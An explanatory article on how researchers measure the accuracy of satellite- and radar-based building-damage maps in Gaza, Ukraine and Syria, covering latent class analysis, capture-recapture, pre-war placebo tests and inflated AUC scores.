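Two sources that each mark a building as damaged or undamaged give four possible patterns of labels. The counts of the four patterns must add up to the number of buildings, so only three can vary freely. Three counts are too few to determine the model's five unknowns, which are prevalence, two recalls and two false-positive rates. With three sources there are seven free counts and seven unknowns, which is just enough.

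Two sources can be enough if the researcher has two districts with different prevalence. Each district gives three free counts, so there are six counts for six unknowns: two prevalences, two recalls and two false-positive rates. But this only works if each source has the same error rates in both districts, which is doubtful when one is a dense refugee camp and the other is farmland.

The three-source model can't test whether the sources make independent errors, because it uses all seven free counts to estimate seven unknowns and so will normally fit the data exactly. Four sources give 15 free counts for nine unknowns, which leaves six for testing.

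### A trial with real crops

In *Global and Local Assessment of Image Classification Quality*, Foody (2022) tested latent class analysis on farmland near Feltwell in England, where researchers had recorded the crop in most of the fields. Four programs had sorted the pixels of images taken from an aircraft in 1986 into six classes: sugar beet, wheat, barley, carrots, potatoes and grass. Foody gave the analysis only the programs' answers, then compared its results with the field records for 320 randomly chosen pixels.

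The analysis estimated how much land each crop covered to within 1.6 percentage points. Its estimates of the programs' recall were less accurate. Of the 24 estimates, one for each program and crop, 16 were too high, five were too low and three were exactly right. The largest errors were about 12 points, for potatoes. The analysis estimated that all four programs had found every potato pixel, but they had found 88 to 92 per cent.

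The field records suggest why. Each of the four programs mislabelled two potato pixels as wheat, presumably the same two. Nothing in the programs' answers could show that the pixels were potatoes. A statistical test had found no significant dependence between the four programs, although all used the same three bands of light.

In another trial with a satellite image, Foody used two classification methods, applying each once to a single band and once to three bands. This time a test did find dependence between the two single-band classifications, and the model fitted better once he allowed for it. The image also showed a drainage ditch, which the analysis assigned to one of the crops with high confidence because the model had no class for anything else. A damage model with only two classes would have the same problem with a half-built house.

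The trial supports using the method to estimate totals under favourable conditions. The programs were good, the classes were easy to tell apart, and nothing was as hard to detect as a cracked wall under an intact roof.

### When two sources miss the same buildings

In the invented town, 3,000 of the 4,000 damaged buildings have visible roof damage and the other 1,000 have damage only to their walls. The analysts mark 90 per cent of the buildings with roof damage as damaged. They mark only 10 per cent of those with wall damage, the same rate as for sound buildings, because buildings with wall damage look like sound ones from above. Their overall recall is therefore 70 per cent.

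The first calculation still gave the right total despite this blind spot, because radar and residents each found both kinds of damage equally well. Their misses were therefore unrelated to the analysts' misses.

The photo program has the same blind spot as the analysts. It also marks 90 per cent of damaged roofs and 10 per cent of damaged walls. The last column of the table shows the resulting counts, and applying latent class analysis to them gives these results:

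| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged buildings | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Analysts' recall | 70% | 90% |
| Photo program's recall | 70% | 90% |
| Residents' recall | 50% | 50% |
| Residents' false-positive rate | 10% | 16% |

The model fits all eight counts perfectly, but it classifies only the buildings with damaged roofs as damaged and treats the 1,000 with damaged walls as sound. When residents correctly report damage to one of these 1,000, the model counts the report as false. It therefore overestimates the accuracy of the two sources that miss wall damage and underestimates the accuracy of the residents' reports, which could have revealed the error.

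A better photo program would not fix this. Even if it found every damaged roof, the estimate would still be 3,000.

A fourth source makes it possible to check the model's fit, but the checks are poor at locating the problem. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 sets of results from four medical tests, with tests 1 and 2 correlated among people who had the disease. The most common check, which looks for correlations that the model leaves unexplained, identified the correct pair in only 12 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged tests 3 and 4, which were independent, in 65 per cent.

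The invented town suggests how this can happen. If it had all four sources, radar and residents would often mark the same 1,000 buildings that analysts and the photo program left unmarked. Someone looking only at the counts could conclude either that the two photo readers miss the same damage or that radar and residents raise the same false alarms. If the model's estimate of damage follows the photo readers, the leftover correlation appears between radar and residents, and the check flags the wrong pair. Okkaoglu and colleagues found that the model tended to overstate the recall of the correlated tests and understate prevalence, as in the invented town.

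Researchers can add terms to the model for pairs of sources whose errors are related. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found that this greatly improved the estimates when they specified the correct pairs in advance. When software chose the pairs, the method did reasonably well in simple cases but often failed to settle on an answer in complicated ones. The analyst therefore has to know which sources have related errors before looking at the counts.

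Another simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming independence was still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. The reverse can happen when the shared blind spot is large, as in the invented town. Taking the analysts' labels as the truth there gives a count of 3,400 damaged buildings, closer to the real 4,000 than the simple model's 3,000, because the analysts' 600 false alarms partly offset their 1,200 misses. It also puts the photo program's recall at 74 per cent, closer to the true 70 per cent than the model's 90.

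### Why different physics helps

The main evidence that sources err independently is how each one works. An overhead photograph, a radar echo and a resident's view of the stairwell can mislead for different reasons. Rain can cause false alarms in radar but gives a resident no reason to report damage, and a shadow that confuses an analyst studying a photograph does not affect radar.

Two programs that analyse the same photograph work from the same shadows, clouds and viewing angle. They may also share training labels and building outlines. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) tests nine damage models for another possible shared fault, in which a program assesses a building partly by the state of the buildings around it. If several programs do this, they could all mark the same intact house in a ruined street as damaged,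 and their agreement would look like confirmation.

Even when two programs often disagree, their errors may not be independent. Robinson and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.32 between their damage map of Turkey and one from a similar Google model. Kappa measures agreement, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The two maps could still miss the same damaged walls and differ mainly on other buildings.

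Medical researchers make similar judgements about whether their tests are independent. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of an intestinal infection in sheep and goats, did not assume that two antibody tests were independent, because both measure the same biological process. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, a study of typhoid in Nairobi, assumed that its three tests were independent because they have different targets. But two of the three detect antibodies, which weakens that argument.

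Using sources that rely on different physics reduces their shared errors but does not remove them. Every source detects a collapsed building more easily than a cracked one, so when one source misses a lightly damaged building, the others are more likely to miss it too. Researchers can limit this effect by analysing destroyed and lightly damaged buildings separately, but they then need sources that record the degree of damage.

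Sources can also depend on each other for social reasons. Residents who have seen a published damage map may report the buildings on it, and analysts may look harder at a street after reading residents' reports. Blind labelling prevents this copying, but analysts still cannot see walls in images taken from overhead.

### Estimating the damage that nobody detected

Capture-recapture, an older relative of latent class analysis, estimates how many buildings are missing from every list. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), Petersen devised it in 1896 to count fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and Lincoln reinvented it in 1930 to count waterfowl. A biologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, and then makes a second catch. If half of the second catch are marked, the biologist concludes that the first catch included about half of all the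 fish.

For two lists of damaged buildings, the estimate is

total = (buildings on list 1 × buildings on list 2) / buildings on both lists

Suppose investigators have removed every false alarm from the lists for the invented town. The analysts' list then has 2,800 buildings, the residents' list has 2,000, and 1,400 are on both. The estimate is 2,800 × 2,000 / 1,400 = 4,000, which is correct. The two lists together contain 3,400 buildings, so 600 are on neither.

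The method fails with the analysts and the photo program, which both missed the same 840 buildings, almost all with damage only to their walls. Each list has 2,800 buildings and 2,440 are on both, so the method estimates a total of about 3,210. The lists together name 3,160, which suggests that both missed only about 50. The large overlap between the lists makes the search look nearly complete.

False alarms have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. If the investigators had left them in, the analysts' list would have 3,400 buildings and the residents' list 2,600, with 1,460 on both, and the estimate would be about 6,050. Two sources rarely make the same false alarm by chance, so most false alarms appear on only one list, and the formula then overestimates how many buildings both lists missed. For this reason, *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete*, a 2026 audit of rooftop solar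 panels, corrects its satellite detections for their own errors before comparing them with an official register. Anyone merging UNOSAT's points with radar detections in Gaza would face both problems.

Researchers cannot test whether two lists are independent, because they don't know how many buildings are on neither list. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) notes that real data often violate the independence assumption. With three lists, researchers can allow for dependence between pairs, but they commonly have to assume that there is no further dependence among all three. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) shows that models which fit the observed lists equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. It recommends publishing no estimate if researchers cannot find a suitable assumption.

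A less drastic option is to replace the assumption with a range. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) develops methods for this. In a simplified version, the investigators might judge that being on the analysts' list multiplies a building's odds of being on the residents' list by between one and two. The number of buildings missing from both lists would then lie between 600 and 1,200, and the total between 4,000 and 4,600, before allowing for chance.

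The range is only as good as the judgement about how strongly the two lists are related. Being on the analysts' list multiplies the odds of being on the photo program's list by about 16. Investigators who assumed that it at most doubles the odds would put the number missing from both lists at no more than about 110, when it is really 840.

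## Can false alarms be measured in places and times without bombing?

Researchers can measure false alarms by running a program, with its settings unchanged, on a place or time without fighting. Such places and times have no new war damage, so everything the program flags is a false alarm. Unlike random samples and comparisons between sources, this test doesn't depend on people judging correctly which buildings are damaged.

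Measuring false alarms where and when there was no bombing is called a placebo test, after the inert pills in drug trials. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar test in social science, where researchers studying a new law often check whether its supposed effect appeared before the law existed. If it did, something else was causing it. In damage mapping, researchers can check whether a program reports damage from before the war. The test measures only false alarms, so a program that never flagged anything would pass.

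### The pre-war run in Gaza

Scher and Van Den Hoek ran their radar program on images from about two years before the war, which they call the counterfactual period, and checked the points that UNOSAT later marked as damaged. In places the program can monitor, it flagged 1.2 per cent of these points before the war (its false-positive rate) and 86.2 per cent during the war (its recall against UNOSAT's labels). With points outside the monitored area included, the figures are 1.1 and 74.8 per cent.

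The program flagged 86.2 per cent of the UN's damage labels during the war and left 98.8 per cent unflagged before it. The abstract gives the average of these figures, 92.5 per cent, as the share of labels detected, but that average is the overall agreement.

The 1.2 per cent false-positive rate is an average over UNOSAT's nine surveys. The rate was 0.29 per cent for the first, in October 2023, and about 1.5 per cent for the last, in September 2024. The program adds the detections from each new image to the earlier ones, so false alarms can accumulate. The September 2024 rate is therefore the better guide to the errors in the final map.

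Even 1.5 per cent may be too low, because the pre-war run used nine images while the wartime monitoring used 61. A rate of 1.5 per cent over nine images would grow to about 10 per cent over 61 if false alarms in different images were unrelated, but would hardly grow if the same places caused them every time. The observed rate rose quickly over the first four surveys and slowly after that, which suggests that many places produced false alarms repeatedly and that the true figure is well below 10 per cent. A pre-war run with 61 images and the second-detection filter, which was not applied to these scores, would give a better estimate.

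Gaza also has few periods without any bombing to test on. Israel bombed it in May 2021, August 2022 and May 2023, so some detections in a test on pre-war data could be real damage.

Racek and colleagues ran their own radar program on data from the months before the war and found that it wrongly flagged about 36 buildings, or 0.021 per cent of Gaza's total, in an average 12-day period. This rate is not comparable with Scher and Van Den Hoek's, because it covers a single 12-day period and the program detects only destroyed buildings.

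A placebo run can also be used to estimate what share of flags are false, as in their Beirut test. The program flagged 361 buildings in the 12 days that included the port explosion of August 2020, and an average of about 11 in the other periods. If errors were as common during the explosion as at other times, about 3 per cent of the 361 flags were false. This estimate doesn't require damage labels or a figure for recall. But the number of false alarms varied widely (the standard deviation was 13), so a quiet period could easily produce two or three times the average. There were also slightly more false alarms after the explosion than before it (13 against 9), probably because people were repairing buildings.

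### Why 99 per cent precision can become 42

Scher and Van Den Hoek used each UNOSAT point twice, as a damaged place during the war and as an undamaged one before it. Half of their test cases are therefore damaged, whatever the state of Gaza. At that prevalence, the program's precision is almost 99 per cent:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

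= (0.5 × 0.862) / (0.5 × 0.862 + 0.5 × 0.012) = 0.986

If only 1 per cent of buildings are damaged, the same two rates give a precision of 42 per cent:

(0.01 × 0.862) / (0.01 × 0.862 + 0.99 × 0.012) = 0.42

The table applies the calculation to an area with 100,000 buildings.

| Buildings really damaged | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (0.1%) | 86 | 1,199 | 7% |
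| 1,000 (1%) | 862 | 1,188 | 42% |
| 10,000 (10%) | 8,620 | 1,080 | 89% |
| 50,000 (50%) | 43,100 | 600 | 99% |

By late 2024 Gaza was close to the bottom row of the table, so false alarms mattered little there. They mattered more at the start of the war. UNOSAT had marked 14,226 buildings by 15 October 2023, about 4 per cent of those on the volunteers' map. With the recall and false-positive rate from that first survey, the program's precision would have been about 90 per cent.

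Mueller, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring War Destruction from Space*, give a more extreme example. Suppose a program detects 90 per cent of the images that show destruction and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the rest. If half the test images show destruction, 86 per cent of its alarms are correct. If 100 of 100,000 images do, it produces 90 correct detections and 14,985 false alarms, so only 0.6 per cent of its alarms are correct. Even in Aleppo, only 2.8 per cent of the image tiles covering populated areas contained a building that UNOSAT had marked as destroyed by September 2016.

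Testing the same places before and during a war can also make the false-positive rate look too low. In Beirut, Racek and colleagues tried using only harbour buildings that the explosion had destroyed, with images of them from other dates as the undamaged cases. They judged the scores "overoptimistic", and the cut-off that scored best wrongly flagged many building pixels elsewhere in the city. For their main scores, they instead drew undamaged cases at random from all the buildings in the area and set the damaged share at 1 per cent.

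### Ukraine far from the front

Dietrich and colleagues also measured false alarms at UNOSAT's points, using images from the year before the invasion. Their program wrongly flagged 22 per cent of the points at its default threshold of 0.5. They raised the threshold to 0.655 to reach 90 per cent precision on the test set. This cut the false-positive rate to 2.7 per cent, but recall fell from 84.6 to 46.5 per cent.

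The program flagged about 2.7 per cent of Ukraine's buildings, which matches its false-positive rate in the pre-war test. If that rate held nationwide, false alarms alone could produce a count as large as the published one.

The two figures measure slightly different things. For the test, the researchers took the highest score among nine pixels around each point, which makes false alarms more likely. For the national count, they averaged the pixels under each building and dropped buildings flagged before the invasion, both of which make false alarms less likely. But they also counted a building if it passed the threshold in any of eight wartime periods, which adds false alarms.

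False alarms cannot explain where the program found the most damage. It flagged 42.6 per cent of buildings in the municipality of Bakhmut, where fighting was intense. The count is doubtful in regions far from the front, which serve as a rough spatial placebo test. Dietrich and colleagues' map placed considerably more of the damage in those regions than the World Bank's estimates of damage costs did. They concluded that construction and other changes unrelated to the war dominated there. In the *Peer Review File* (2025) published with their paper, they acknowledged that the program could not tell these changes from war damage. A user who wants a national total could leave those regions out, but would then miss real strikes there.

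Once the researchers drop buildings flagged before the invasion, the false-alarm rate for that pre-war year is zero by construction, so the year can no longer serve as a placebo test. To measure how many false alarms remain in the count, they would need another pre-war period that they had not used for filtering or training.

### Changes that only war brings

A pre-war run can measure false alarms from ordinary causes, such as building work, rain and crops, but not from changes that happen only in war. In *Mapping Destruction* (2026), Van Den Hoek told Sharp that the changes to Gaza's landscape included tents, new military roads and the "yellow line", which marks the edge of the area Israel held after the October 2025 ceasefire. The space news site Supercluster reported that some farmland had become parking lots for Israeli tanks. In Undark's *In Gaza, Satellites Show 157,200 Damaged or Destroyed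 Buildings* (2024), the geographer He Yin described fields that might still be intact but had nothing growing in them because of the war. If a radar pixel covers both an undamaged house and a tank park, the program may flag the house as damaged.

In Gaza's cities, a bigger problem is probably that the program marks sound houses beside ruins as damaged. This error could hardly occur before the war, when there were no fresh ruins next door. If half the buildings in a district were damaged and the program wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the sound ones, its precision there would be about 81 per cent rather than 99 per cent.

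Some peacetime errors may become rarer in war, since most civilian building work presumably stops. The pre-war rate measures only peacetime errors, so the wartime rate of false alarms could be higher or lower, though higher seems more likely in a dense city under bombardment.

Researchers can study some of the missing errors separately. They could measure the effect of neighbouring ruins in peacetime, at sites where a contractor has demolished one building and left those around it standing. They could also use the dataset in *Changes in Gaza* (2025), which has separate labels for building damage, new buildings, new camps, farmland damage, greenhouse damage and new greenhouses, to check how often a damage program mistakes each of the other changes for building damage.

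### A stable area across the border

Something could also have gone wrong with the satellite or the weather during the war itself. To check this, Scher and Van Den Hoek compared Gaza with an area in the desert of southern Israel that had no reports of extensive damage. They measured how much the distribution of coherence values in each area changed between periods, using the Hellinger distance:

H = √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ))

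To calculate H, a researcher sorts the pixels into bins by coherence. pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i in one period, and qᵢ is the share in the other. H is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For example, suppose that in one period 20 per cent of pixels have low coherence, 30 per cent medium and 50 per cent high. If the low and high shares are swapped in the other period, H is 0.26.

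| Area | Between the two pre-war periods | From the counterfactual period to the war | From the pre-war baseline to the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Southern Israel | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The Israeli area changed no more during the war than between the two pre-war periods, while Gaza changed a great deal. This makes it very unlikely that a fault in the satellite, a processing error or weather across the region caused Gaza's drop in coherence.

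Scher and Van Den Hoek interpret a Hellinger distance above 0.65 as meaning that two thirds of the distributions no longer overlap. But the Hellinger distance does not measure that share directly. At a distance of 0.66, the share that does not overlap can be anywhere from about 44 to 83 per cent.

A desert is also an easy control area because it has few of the orchards, building sites and tightly packed houses that cause many of the errors in Gaza. An undamaged town with similar buildings and farmland would be a harder test. The Hellinger distance also gives no false-alarm rate, because it compares whole areas instead of individual pixels. If coherence fell in one street and rose by the same amount in another, the distance would be zero. Running the full program on the control area and counting its detections would give a rate.

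*Trust-Aware Multimodal Data Fusion for Yield Estimation* (2025) ran a similar test with street-level photographs. It measured how often AI models detected damage in 25 images of undamaged places, including Beirut before the explosion, New York and Albuquerque. That sample is too small to establish a low error rate, since a model that made no mistakes on it could still have a true false-positive rate as high as 11 per cent.

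### Does the damage signal last?

Rubble usually stays where it is but wet ground dries out, so Scher and Van Den Hoek checked how soon the program flagged the same place again. It did so within 12 days for 63.6 per cent of first detections and within 31 days for 79.5 per cent. On any one date, the area still unconfirmed a month later was at most 3 square kilometres, or 3.2 per cent of the area detected as damaged.

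These figures suggest that one bad image or a wet week did not cause most of the detections. They do not rule out lasting changes such as a new roof or an army road.

Later confirmations are weaker evidence. The program confirmed 99 per cent of first detections within 176 days, but much of Gaza was destroyed in that time. If the program wrongly flagged a house in November and a strike destroyed it in March, the March detection would count as confirming the false alarm. The pre-war images allow a better comparison. If false alarms in the pre-war run also lasted for a month about 80 per cent of the time, a second detection would do little to distinguish damage from error.

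### What happened during the truce

Israel and Hamas observed a truce from 24 to 30 November 2023. Scher and Van Den Hoek's program had found about 2,300 newly damaged buildings a day over the first six weeks of the war. Between the satellite images of 22 and 29 November, it found about 500 a day, a fall of 78 per cent.

Building work and the gradual loss of coherence would not have slowed because of a truce. If such steady causes produced every detection during the truce, they would account for only about 22 per cent of the earlier rate. The true share is probably lower, because fighting and air strikes continued from 22 to 24 November and caused some of the new damage.

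Another possible explanation is that the program was running out of undamaged buildings to flag. This could apply in the north, where more than half of buildings were already damaged, but the fall was steepest in the south. The rate fell by 91 per cent in Rafah, where only 5.2 per cent had been damaged by the end of the truce, and by 86 per cent in Khan Younis, where 10.3 per cent had. New damage in Khan Younis rose again when Israel attacked the city in December.

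The truce cannot reveal every kind of false alarm. If the program flags intact houses because their neighbours have collapsed, those errors also stop when the bombing stops. Errors from army roads or new camps may continue, but a one-week pause is too short to separate them from real damage.

Scher and Van Den Hoek suggest using the method to monitor ceasefires, and Van Den Hoek told Sharp in December 2025 that they were still mapping damage in Gaza after the October truce. Monitoring a ceasefire is difficult because very few buildings may be newly damaged in any one week. If the pre-war errors were spread evenly over the nine images, each image would add false alarms at about 0.17 per cent of places. For the roughly 282,000 buildings the program can monitor, that is nearly 500 false alarms per image before the second-detection filter. A few hundred new detections during a ceasefire would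 therefore be weak evidence of violations. A cluster of them in one place would be stronger evidence, and photographs could then show what had happened there.

### Do detections follow the bombing?

A program that detects bomb damage should find more of it close to strikes than farther away. Racek and colleagues found this pattern in Beirut, where the evidence for destruction weakened with distance from the explosion in an almost perfect circle. Ordinary building work would not produce that pattern. If the detections had shown no relation to the explosion, the program would probably have been responding to something else, or its map would have been misaligned.

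No complete public list exists of the thousands of strikes in Gaza, so Scher and Van Den Hoek make a rough comparison with the number of bombs. According to a leaked US intelligence assessment, Israel had dropped 29,000 air-to-ground munitions by mid-December 2023. If all of them were 227-kilogram bombs that destroyed everything within 31 metres, and none of the destroyed areas overlapped, they would have damaged 88 square kilometres. The program detected 79 square kilometres of damage. This is weak support, because many bombs were larger, many of the areas must have overlapped, and shelling and demolitions also caused damage.

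Researchers can also compare detections with the dates of known attacks. Mueller and colleagues did this for Syria, using a separate database of heavy-weapons attacks. Detections should rise after an attack, not before. An earlier rise could mean that the recorded dates are wrong, that the database missed earlier attacks, or that the program is responding to something else.

The choice of distance and time window can change the result of such a check. Michler, Josephson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Treatment Geometry and Causal Identification with Earth Observation Data* that several definitions of who was exposed to an event can be reasonable for the same question, so a researcher should try several distances and time windows. Even a clear decline in detected damage with distance would not identify every false alarm, because real blast damage and errors from large radar pixels both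 become less common farther from a strike.

### Other orbits, thresholds and fixed settings

Three Sentinel-1 orbits cover Gaza, two northbound and one southbound. If a large building appears collapsed from only one orbit, the program may be responding to a change in viewing angle or an echo that appears in the wrong place. The damage may still be real, since Dietrich and colleagues show examples from Ukraine in which destruction changes the radar echo clearly from one direction and hardly at all from another. Agreement between orbits does not prove war damage, because a new building can also change the echo from every direction. Comparing orbits is therefore most useful for finding errors caused by viewing angle.

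Changing the threshold shows which conclusions depend on it. The total number of damaged buildings will almost always change, as the large fall in Dietrich and colleagues' recall suggests. The ranking of districts by damage, or the slowdown during a truce, should change much less. If a district is among the worst damaged at one reasonable threshold and among the least damaged at another, the map cannot support a claim about its rank.

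These checks are more convincing if researchers choose the settings before they see the results. They could preregister the study by publishing the threshold, the quiet period, the control area and the rule for counting a building before running the program on the war. Otherwise they might try several versions and, without meaning to mislead anyone, keep the one with the fewest false alarms in the pre-war run, which would make the published false-alarm rate too low.

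Racek and colleagues' Gaza test comes close to this standard because they took their cut-off from Mariupol rather than tuning it to make Gaza's pre-war months look quiet. Scher and Van Den Hoek released their first Gaza map within seven days of the start of the war. Dated early maps can partly substitute for preregistration, because anyone can compare them with later versions and ask why the settings or building outlines changed.

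## Does a method that worked in one war work in the next?

Researchers can measure a program's false alarms in a new war zone by running it on images from before the fighting, but measuring recall requires damaged buildings that someone has already labelled. Racek and colleagues point out that a newly attacked region has no labels at first. Until labels are available, mapmakers have to rely on accuracy scores from earlier wars.

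### The twelve-city test

Ballinger tested the Pixel-Wise T-Test, which looks for radar echoes whose average strength has shifted by much more than their usual variation, on 633,199 buildings in Gaza, eight Ukrainian cities, Mosul in Iraq, and Aleppo and Raqqa in Syria. He counted a building as damaged if a UNOSAT damage point lay within 10 metres of its outline, and as undamaged otherwise. The table shows three of these twelve places. Its false-positive rates are calculated from the other columns and are approximate, because Ballinger weights buildings by area and the calculation weights them equally.

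| City | Damaged | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raqqa | 45% | 0.64 | 0.91 | about 42% | 0.77 |
| Gaza | 34% | 0.53 | 0.82 | about 37% | 0.81 |
| Kharkiv | 0.85% | 0.25 | 0.32 | about 0.8% | 0.82 |

The T-Test performed best on precision and recall in Raqqa and worst in Kharkiv. However, flagging every building as damaged would give a precision of 0.45 in Raqqa and less than 0.01 in Kharkiv. The T-Test improved on that baseline by a factor of about 1.4 in Raqqa and about 29 in Kharkiv.

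AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is not affected by how much damage there is. It is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen damaged building a higher score than a randomly chosen undamaged one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program 1. AUC is slightly higher for Kharkiv than for Raqqa.

In Gaza, too, precision changed more over time than AUC did. Ballinger's first labels date from 7 January 2024, and the later benchmark in the *Pixel-Wise T-Test* package uses labels from 3 May, when 57 per cent of buildings were damaged. Precision rose from 0.53 to 0.70, while AUC rose only from 0.81 to 0.83. The January precision is probably too low, because Ballinger's radar window started on the date of the UN survey and ran for two more months of bombing. Any building hit in those months counted as a false alarm.

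The lowest AUC of the twelve, 0.70, was in Aleppo. Ballinger thinks the results in Syria and Iraq were probably weaker because his "before" images there already contained a good deal of fighting. If he is right, the method should work better in a war that starts suddenly than in one that flares up again after years of shelling.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee a usable map. The highest AUC in the later benchmark, 0.93, was for Kremenchuk in central Ukraine, where UNOSAT marked about 30 of 27,497 buildings as damaged. At that AUC, a typical damaged building still scores lower than about 7 per cent of the undamaged ones, or about 2,000 buildings in Kremenchuk. Precision and recall there were both under 3 per cent.

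### Why Ukraine scores higher than its cities

Ballinger reports an AUC of 0.88 for Ukraine as a whole. The AUCs for the eight cities average 0.80 and range from 0.72 in Mariupol and Sievierodonetsk to 0.88 in Chernihiv. Chernihiv reaches 0.89 in a second version of the test, which uses equal numbers of damaged and undamaged buildings. It is odd for a whole country to do as well as its best city. This happens because the national AUC also compares damaged buildings in one city with undamaged buildings in another.

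When all the buildings are pooled, a damaged building in one city can be paired with an undamaged building in another. Ballinger's building counts imply that about 91 per cent of the possible pairs span two cities. Kharkiv has 57 per cent of the undamaged buildings and Mariupol has 38 per cent of the damaged ones, so a typical pair is a damaged building in Mariupol and an undamaged one in Kharkiv. Scores are probably higher throughout Mariupol, since rubble and blurred pixels raise the scores of intact buildings too. The program can then score the damaged building higher than the one in Kharkiv without being able to tell it from its undamaged neighbours.

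Pooling buildings from different cities can make a useless program look accurate. In an invented example, City A has 900 damaged buildings and 100 intact ones, and City B has 100 damaged and 900 intact. The program scores every building in A above every building in B and orders the buildings within each city at random, so its AUC is 0.5 in each city. When the cities are pooled, it ranks the damaged building higher in all 810,000 pairs that match a damaged building in A with an intact one in B, in none of the 10,000 opposite pairs, and in half of the 180,000 pairs within a single city. That is 900,000 of a million pairs, an AUC of 0.90.

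The T-Test does far better than that. If all buildings counted equally, its Ukrainian scores would mean it correctly ranks about 79 per cent of same-city pairs and about 89 per cent of cross-city pairs. The higher figure is relevant to someone choosing which parts of Ukraine to inspect first, but someone with a map of Mariupol should expect a score of 0.72.

Pooling the cities can also lower the AUC. It is 0.78 for all twelve cities together, slightly below the average of 0.79 when each city is evaluated separately, presumably because intact buildings in one war sometimes score higher than damaged buildings in another.

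### Programs trained somewhere else

The T-Test needs no training. Programs that learn from labelled examples can lose more accuracy when they are used in a new place. The best-known case is Hannes Mueller and colleagues' 2021 network for six Syrian cities. According to Ballinger's summary, its AUC was between 0.8 and 0.91 when they trained and tested it on the same city. When they trained it only on Aleppo, the average AUC for the other cities fell to 0.7, and Raqqa's fell from 0.87 to 0.58.

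Ballinger compares his 0.77 for Raqqa with that 0.58. The comparison is loose, because the network scored image tiles and the T-Test scores buildings, but it suggests that a simple method can beat a network that was not trained on the city. The network trained with local labels did better than either.

Researchers have tried using labelled examples from natural disasters because there are many more of them than from wars. *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* took four networks that had won a competition on natural-disaster damage and ran them unchanged on Mariupol. The table gives their F1 scores before and after training on local labels.

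| Task in Mariupol | Unchanged | Trained locally |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged or undamaged, single networks | 56–60% | 54–69% |
| Damaged or undamaged, average of all four | 65% | 67% |
| Recognising moderate damage, single networks | 31–42% | 67–72% |

The networks' ability to tell damaged from undamaged buildings transferred fairly well, but their ability to grade the damage did not. According to the paper, this is because war damage looks different from storm or earthquake damage. Part of the gap may also come from definitions, because the networks had learned a different scale, with "minor" and "major" damage. Local training did not always help. It made the largest network worse, probably because the network memorised the small training set.

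Scores also drop when models move from one disaster to the next. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, review results on BRIGHT, a dataset of optical and radar images. For each damage class, the main score divides the area that both the map and the labels put in that class by the area that either puts there. It then averages the results over the classes. Models given labels from the disaster they were mapping scored about 50 per cent. Models given no labels from a new disaster scored under 40 per cent, and the best of them rose from 39.4 to 43.2 per cent after seeing a minimal set of labelled examples.

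Many researchers hoped that general-purpose models, which developers train on huge numbers of unlabelled satellite images and then adapt to particular tasks, would close this gap. So far these models have mostly reduced the labelling work. On a flood-mapping task, one kept its score above 80 per cent with half as many labelled images. But on the main natural-disaster benchmark, the best general-purpose model in one comparison that Cioppa and colleagues cite scored 77.6, against 81.8 for a network designed to assess damage.

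There is less evidence from war. Ślesiński, Karwowska and Lewińska (2026), in *Fusion of AlphaEarth Embeddings and Sentinel-1 Time-Series*, tested Google's AlphaEarth, which condenses a year of satellite data about each 10-metre square into 64 numbers. They measured how much those numbers changed between 2021 and 2022 in seven Ukrainian cities. The average AUC was 0.593, against 0.657 for their version of the T-Test. A summary of a whole year is poorly suited to detecting a building that collapsed on a single day. A fixed mixture of 40 per cent AlphaEarth and 60 per cent T-Test reached 0.676.

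Vision-language models, which take images and answer in words, are newer still. *GeBDA* (2026) gives the open model Gemma a pair of images from before and after a disaster and gets back a list of boxes, each with a damage grade. It describes its results as promising and its implementation as preliminary. Robinson and colleagues built an early system that separates buildings from background correctly 93 per cent of the time without special training, but they say it is still unclear how reliably it can grade damage more finely. *DisasterInsight* (Tehrani et al., 2026) adds that existing benchmarks reveal little about how such models judge individual buildings. These results concern natural disasters or plain building detection, so they don't show how accurate the models would be in a war.

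### How test scores get inflated

Some published scores seem to show that a method would work in another war but don't, because the test buildings stand next to the training buildings. Neighbouring buildings appear in the same image, with the same haze and season, and are often built in the same style.

Matarova and Suleimenova (2026), in *Satellite-based Conflict Damage Detection*, report an AUC of 0.911 from free optical images with 10-metre pixels. They cut images of 22 Ukrainian places into squares 640 metres wide and used 60 per cent for training, 20 per cent for tuning and 20 per cent for testing, so the test squares come from the same places as the training squares. Before dividing the squares, they also added 748 flipped or rotated copies of damaged ones. If the division was random, about 180 of the roughly 800 damaged test squares had a flipped or rotated version in the training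 set.

A network can also score well by recognising the place. If most squares from Rubizhne are damaged and most from Sumy are not, it only has to tell the two cities apart, just as in the pooled AUC. Networks are good at recognising where an image came from. In an experiment that Cioppa and colleagues cite, one identified which of three photo collections an image belonged to 84.7 per cent of the time. Matarova and Suleimenova report no score for a city left out of training, and they say use outside Ukraine needs its own tests.

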